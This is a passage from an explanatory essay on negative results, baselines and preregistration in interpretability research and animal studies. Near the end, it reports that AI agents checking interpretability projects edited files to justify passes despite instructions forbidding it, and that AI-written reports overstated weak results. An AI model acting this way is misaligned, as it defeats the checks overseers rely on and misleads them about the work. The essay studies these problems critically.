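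In the same exchange, Marks accepted that stronger baselines had weakened some earlier successes. One was the study of classifier bias, which was among the three successes that Kantamneni and colleagues had listed. Deleting words that reveal gender turned out to work well there too. Marks took this to mean that the task had been easier than expected, and was less confident that the SAE method would work on a harder one.

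### Random networks

Researchers can also test SAEs on models where there should be little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which words in a text activated the feature.

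In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. A control in which words had no consistent representation scored near chance, so the test could give low scores when there was nothing to explain. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that these scores distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

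This doesn't show that the features of trained models are imaginary. A random network still passes on information about its input, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to a particular word, and the explanation "responds to this word" will be correct. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers, as we would expect if they represented abstract concepts, but the explanation scores didn't reflect this difference.

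The paper first appeared under the broader title "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". It now says explicitly that SAEs may capture things in trained models that are absent from random ones. Its results show that a high average score doesn't prove an SAE has found something the model learned.

For anyone estimating prevalence, the random model supplies the false-positive rate. If 80% of features pass some test in a trained model and 70% pass in a random one, the earlier formula gives, for a test that never misses a learned feature:

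*p* = (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.33

These numbers are invented, but they show how an impressive 80% could mean that the model learned only a third of its features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this kind of comparison routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions because it ran many tests without correcting for the number. In a similar demonstration, Méloux and colleagues found that some activity in a language model with random weights was significantly correlated with whether film reviews were positive.

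The analogy isn't exact, because the salmon could not see the photographs, whereas the random model did receive the words of the reviews. But in both cases, a researcher could easily mistake the result for evidence of understanding. When Méloux and colleagues required probes to beat a random network, some false discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects were much smaller. They call this requirement "a very low bar", because a method can beat a random network and still give one of several incompatible explanations.

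### Random features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the SAE instead of the model. They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of these features.

All four tested SAE designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones.

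The features' uneven frequencies help explain the low recovery. Given the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features should account for about 59% of all feature appearances, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore copy its input fairly well while missing most of the features. This matters most to someone looking for a rare concept. In a simpler test where all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly every one, so SAEs do not always fail this way.

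For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part fixed at random values, or kept close to them. The table shows how accurately each SAE copied the model's activity, and how well researchers could use it to change one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. (The two columns come from different SAE designs.)

| SAE | Accuracy of the copy | Changing one fact |
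|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Patterns kept near random starting values | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Patterns fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

According to the abstract, the random baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", but the figures it gives are close to those in the second row, where the restriction was loosest. There, each pattern could move until its cosine similarity with its starting value fell to 0.8. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0.) That leaves a lot of room to learn in the model's 2,304-dimensional space. A pattern at the limit can have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any given direction, compared with roughly 0.02 for a typical random pattern. So the second row shows only that SAEs do well with limited learning.

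The stricter baselines were clearly worse at both tasks in the table but did surprisingly well at probing. When the patterns were fixed at random, the best single feature predicted a concept with 70% accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that when an SAE has tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

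### What a useful negative result needs

The two cases on practical tasks suggest that a negative result is informative only if the baseline is strong and researchers have made a serious attempt to get the method to work. An SAE that loses to a good linear probe might have beaten a bad one. Smith and colleagues' negative result is more informative because they tried to improve their SAEs before giving up on them.

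The study must be sensitive enough to detect a gain that would matter. Before running it, researchers can decide on the smallest gain worth having, then use enough datasets to make the margin of error smaller than that gain. Finding no gain on three datasets would be weak evidence that there is none. Including a case where the method should work also helps, because failing to find a benefit is evidence against the method only if the test could have detected one.

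Other researchers then have to be able to find and cite the result, which a forum post allows to some extent. Korznikov and colleagues cite the post by Smith and colleagues, and the forum's moderators promoted it partly because it reported negative results. But many results are harder to find. In the same discussion as Marks, another researcher recalled comparing linear probes with other simple methods in 2023. Those results appeared only as one figure in a paper on a broader subject, and the researcher thought in hindsight that they might have deserved their own paper.

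The replies to Heap and colleagues are similarly scattered. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point to a discussion on X in which researchers defended Heap and colleagues' claims and cleared up misunderstandings. Marks wrote in one post that people had already done the experiment at least three times. Someone who reads only Heap and colleagues' paper will not see that discussion, and the posts could disappear.

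These examples don't show how many failed SAE experiments remain unpublished. Failed SAE experiments, like failed circuit searches, usually leave no public record.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for results that don't fit in a paper, such as failed experiments, replications and criticisms of a single figure. Researchers would upload code and data to a repository that others could comment on and extend. Each claim would have a page linking to the evidence for and against it, so a negative result would appear next to the claim it contradicts. Contributors' profiles would list their reviews and replications, which might help them get credit for work that currently brings little prestige.

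Giving researchers credit for negative results and reproductions may be the hardest part. Lan and colleagues note that journals for both already exist, so a lack of places to publish can't be the whole explanation. Their platform would work only if many people used it, and they acknowledge that it has no users yet. Second Look Research has the narrower aim of doing its own replications of interpretability and AI safety studies and releasing them openly. This relies less on volunteers, but it can only retest experiments that someone has already reported.

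## Registering a study before the results are known

The Utrecht figures Ellis cites on how many animal studies get published come from *Publication rate in preclinical research* (van der Naald, Wenker and colleagues, 2020), which followed each study from ethics approval to publication.

### From approval to publication

Three departments had 104 applications approved in 2008 and 2009, and researchers let Van der Naald's team read 95 of them. The team removed training courses, one file it could not open, and 20 studies that never took place, which left 67. By 2016, 46% of these had led to a full paper, and 40 (60%) had led to a full paper or a conference abstract. The team searched again in 2019 and found no new publications.

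The publications accounted for only 26% of the animals, and most of the missing animals came from studies that had led to a publication. Those 40 studies had used 4,402 of the 5,590 animals, and they accounted for about 2,900 of the 4,100 missing. Counting only how many studies led to a paper would therefore miss most of the gap.

This method is more direct than a funnel plot. Sena and colleagues estimated that one in seven stroke experiments was missing, but their estimate assumed that missing results had made the funnel lopsided. Van der Naald's team knew which studies had gone ahead and how many animals each had used, so it didn't need that assumption.

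The two estimates are not directly comparable, because one counts experiments on stroke and the other counts study protocols, mostly on the heart. With only 67 protocols, the 95% interval for the 60% publication rate runs from about 48% to 71%. The Utrecht count also doesn't include the unpublished experiments' results, so it can't show how much the published effects are inflated.

Ethics applications in the Netherlands are confidential, which is why the team needed consent. A public registry would let anyone make the same count.

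### Two registries and about 500 studies

Van der Naald and several colleagues helped set up such a registry, preclinicaltrials.eu, which opened in April 2018. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment opened the Animal Study Registry in January 2019. Both are free, and both let researchers hide an entry for a time so competitors can't copy the idea.

Few researchers use the registries for animal studies. Kistermann, Strunk and colleagues (2026), in *Preregistration of Preclinical Animal Studies as a Tool for Refinement*, counted 265 studies on the German registry and 262 on preclinicaltrials.eu on 21 May 2026, excluding hidden entries. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry for studies in people, lists more than 530,000. Pellegrini and Toelch (2026), in *The long horizon of animal study preregistration*, report 550 preregistered animal studies worldwide as of 2025.

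For *A survey of researchers' attitudes to preregistration in animal research*, Priboi, Mayer and colleagues (2026) invited all 1,385 people licensed to direct animal experiments in Switzerland, and 418 took part. Only 10% of respondents had ever preregistered a study, and 39% had never heard of the practice. The most common objections were bureaucracy (78%), time (71%) and loss of flexibility (66%).

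Kistermann and colleagues timed eleven staff members at a German institute as they registered two real studies on both sites. The first registration took 100 minutes on average, and the fourth took 24. Nearly everyone started with the German site, which may be slower, so we can't attribute the whole drop to practice. The participants also had finished protocols to copy from, so the figures cover filling in the form but not the harder work of deciding on a plan.

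Pellegrini and Toelch point out that researchers may depart from a registered plan as long as they report the change, so the worry about flexibility is partly a misunderstanding. In *Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research*, people who had never preregistered anything reported most of the barriers, while those who had done so mainly described benefits. However, people who already liked the idea were probably more likely to try it.

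Persuading researchers to register their studies may not be enough. Registration became normal for clinical trials after leading medical journals required it for publication. *A call to implement preclinical study registration in animal ethics review* (Jeffers, MacLellan and colleagues, 2023) proposes making it part of the ethics approval that animal researchers already need. In the Swiss survey, nearly half the participants said a requirement would influence them, and almost a third said nothing would.

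### Registered reports

A registered report goes further than a registered plan, which doesn't oblige anyone to publish the result. Before anyone knows the results, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal, reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal decides whether to publish the study. Ellis considers this the most practical first step for animal research in neuroscience.

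Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers chosen at random from those that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper had a positive result in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

This doesn't prove that the format caused the difference, because researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer registered reports for testing risky ideas or trying to replicate findings they doubt.

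Even so, the choice of hypotheses can't easily explain a figure as high as 96%. If a share *t* of the tested hypotheses is true, and false ones pass 5% of the time, then:

share of positive results = *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

At 90% power, the registered reports' 44% rate of positive results implies that about 46% of their hypotheses were true, which is believable. For the ordinary papers, power would have to average 96% even if every hypothesis were true, yet Nord and colleagues found a median power of 50% for the psychology studies in their sample. Selective reporting or flexible analysis almost certainly raised the ordinary papers' rate, but the calculation can't show how much of the gap registered reports would close.

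Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish is a weaker remedy. Researchers can still leave a negative result unpublished, and they can depart from the plan. Clayson's team checked 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. So far 92 have led to papers, and only 15 of those (16%) kept fully to the plan. Plans often turn out to be unworkable, so a departure isn't misconduct. But readers can discover it only by comparing the paper with the plan, and few do.

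### Two interpretability studies with fixed tests

Registration is voluntary in circuit research. Mahale registered a plan for the indirect-object task, and other interpretability studies in 2026 also specified their tests in advance.

Researchers commonly score an explanation of an SAE feature by having a language model read the explanation and some text with certain words marked, then judge whether the marked words fit. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored test items for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The language models averaged 84% accuracy. A rule that ignored the explanation and only counted the marks reached 97%, because the software had put more marks on the examples that did not fit.

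A second clue was that the word that most strongly activated the feature usually sat in the middle of the excerpt. Chen preregistered a test of whether this clue distorted the ranking of features, using 49 features and a single scoring model. The rule was to declare harm only if scores on the flawed items correlated more strongly with the clue than with scores on clean text. The correlation was 0.51 with the clue and 0.73 with the clean scores, so Chen concluded that harm had not been shown. Without the preregistered rule, Chen could easily have reported only the 0.51 and called the rankings unreliable.

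The test was not very sensitive. When Chen later tried it on artificial rankings, it detected harm only once the clue made up about 60% of the score.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four thresholds for claiming to understand a tiny transformer that keeps track of nested brackets.

| What McCann compared | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the description and the model (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
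| Weights of the description and the model (squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

McCann explains that three of the four tests passed because they could not fail. The "description" was the trained model itself with labels added, so the weights had to match. The last two tests used a prediction method that equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity. Only the first was a real test. It narrowly failed, and McCann reported the miss instead of moving the threshold.

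The original plan named a different prediction method, which clearly failed in all five copies of the model, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann then replaced it with a method that would pass automatically. McCann discloses the replacement but calls a change to the training procedure the project's "one deviation" from the plan. McCann also ran a harder test, using one copy of the model to predict effects in another, and the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

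### Who can check the date

A plan is useful to outsiders only if they can tell when it was written. Chen's plan is in a file due to be released with the code, and Chen mentions no outside timestamp. McCann refers to an earlier position piece but mentions no registry entry when setting out the thresholds.

Other machine-learning studies from 2026 kept better records, though some were stronger than others. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses "pre-registered" to mean that the researchers saved a dated file and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They acknowledge that these records are local. A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but it can't prove when that was unless an outsider holds a copy.

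A public repository is better because readers can check that nobody rewrote the prediction to fit the result. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of SAE features and found the opposite. Its plan, the plan's single revision and the data are all in a public repository.

Repositories have a weakness too, because their owners can rewrite the history. This happened once during *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a robotics study, and the researchers disclosed it. The gap between plan and data can also be short. In the same study, the researchers added one rule to the repository two minutes before the runs it governed, and another about five hours before its data.

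An independent registry avoids the problem by recording the date itself. One such registry, the Open Science Framework, accepts studies from any field. Priboi and colleagues registered their Swiss survey there on 25 June 2024, one day before the survey closed. They state openly that they registered during data collection, but a reader who saw only the word "preregistered" would assume they had registered before it began.

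### What a circuit registration would contain

The *Recommended set* of the ARRIVE guidelines for animal studies describes a protocol as covering the research question, the key design features and the analysis plan. A circuit study needs the same three parts. The table sketches a registration entry for a new test of the indirect-object circuit, with invented numbers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
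| Behaviour | Choosing the next name after a passage that names two people, one of them twice |
| Population | Every such passage in a named public collection of text, found by a published script |
| Model | GPT-2 small, in a stated version |
| Exploratory prompts | 500 drawn at random, for finding the circuit and settling the method |
| Held-out prompts | 200 more, drawn after registration |
| Ablation | Replace each connection outside the circuit with its average over the exploratory prompts |
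| Metric | The circuit alone prefers the same name as the full model, and ablating the circuit at least halves the model's margin for that name |
| Success threshold | At least 115 of the 200 held-out prompts meet both conditions |
| Controls | Random circuits of the same size meet both conditions on no more than 10% of prompts |
| Failure | Publish the count whatever it is; a prompt that crashes the code counts as a failure |

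Many of these entries specify choices, such as what to ablate, that changed the results in earlier retests. Drawing passages from ordinary text also avoids the original study's reliance on 15 templates.

The threshold of 115 is for testing the claim that the circuit works on more than half of the population. A sample of 200 prompts would reach 115 only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 50%, and about 79% of the time if it were 60%. A team that wanted a better chance of detecting a 60% rate would need more prompts.

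A plan should also distinguish a failed prediction from a test that did not work. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during training, sorts its predictions into passed, failed and unscoreable, and an unscoreable prediction can never become a pass. Researchers should expect some specific predictions to fail. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a paper on merging models, 7 of the 14 original predictions held, 4 failed and 3 gave split results.

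### Exploration that nobody can script

One objection to registration is that researchers can discover things they didn't plan to look for. If Lindsey and colleagues had registered a plan before studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, it would have described a test of whether the model improvises them. They found instead that it picks rhyming words before writing the line.

Only the confirmatory stage of research needs to be registered in advance. As Ellis notes, forming a hypothesis after seeing the results is a problem only in research that claims to test one. Lindsey's team could have published the carrot poem without registration, as exploration showing that Haiku can plan, and then registered a study counting how often it does so in 100 new poems.

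Researchers can mix the two stages in one paper if they label them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models handle the intermediate steps of a calculation, includes a table with the status of every analysis. For some analyses, the researchers fixed thresholds before the run. Others were pilots, exploratory tests, or later ideas for which the researchers wrote down, before seeing the result, how they would interpret it.

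A registered plan can still change during a study. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the researchers amended their plan three times and posted each amendment publicly before the runs it affected.

### Experiments that cost almost nothing

A more serious objection is that a researcher can run a quick experiment in private and register it afterwards. This is hard to do with mice that take 134 days to die, but a circuit test may take minutes, and a registration timestamp can't show whether someone had already run it.

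Researchers can partly solve the problem by drawing the held-out prompts after registration. In the plan, they could commit to choosing the prompts with a future public random number, such as a lottery result. Even if they had already tried the circuit on other prompts, its success rate on the new ones would be an unbiased estimate.

A research team could still choose which studies to register, for example by privately testing 20 behaviours and registering only the five that worked. To prevent this, the team would have to register the list of behaviours before starting on any of them. Even then, readers would still be relying partly on trust.

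### Thresholds on the wrong measurement

Registration also can't fix a bad metric, as McCann's three automatic passes show. In a subtler case, Chen trained a small scorer on the flawed test items and wanted to know whether it had learned to ignore the explanations. One registered condition required the scorer to keep at least half its score when the explanation was blank. It kept 12%, so the verdict was "not shown".

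The scorer had not been trained on blank explanations, however, so its result with a blank may only reflect the unfamiliar input. When Chen trained the same kind of scorer without explanations, it reached 83% of the first scorer's score. Most of that score could therefore be achieved without explanations, and the registered condition had suggested the wrong conclusion. Registration ensured that Chen reported that condition's result, but the extra control was more informative.

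Reviewers of a registered report might have spotted both problems before the experiments ran. They could have asked McCann how a model could fail to match itself, or asked Chen to include the second scorer from the start. This is a good reason to prefer registered reports to plans that only the researcher has read, at least for claims that other people will rely on.

### Checking papers against their code

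Someone also has to compare the finished paper with what the researchers did. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents, to do this. It reads an interpretability project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments, and works through a checklist that includes whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the findings hold on new data or another model.

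MechEvalAgent was tested on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten written by people. Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported another 51 that the experts had not.

Several of the problems are kinds of selection. AI agents wrote the reports in the three examples that follow. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the code calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples, and the report did not mention this. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full set, so the omission did not make the result look stronger. In a project on the indirect-object task, the report claimed strong support for a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In a third project, ablating the circuit did less damage than ablating random components.

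The 51 extra failures are not all serious. The system ran three times on each project, and an item failed if any run failed it, which increases the number of failures. Many of the disagreements with the experts were about whether repeated blocks of code were redundant, which doesn't affect whether a finding is true. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project was checked by only one of them.

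In early runs, the agents sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues then restricted the agents' access to the files and tracked every change. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system took between half an hour and an hour, so it could be useful as a first check before a human review.

A system like this can't find an experiment that nobody uploaded. It also needs a plan to compare with the code, and the ten human-written projects often had none. Bai and colleagues took the goals and methods from the finished papers instead, so the check could not show whether the plan had changed after the results were known. A dated registration would have given the system an earlier plan to use.
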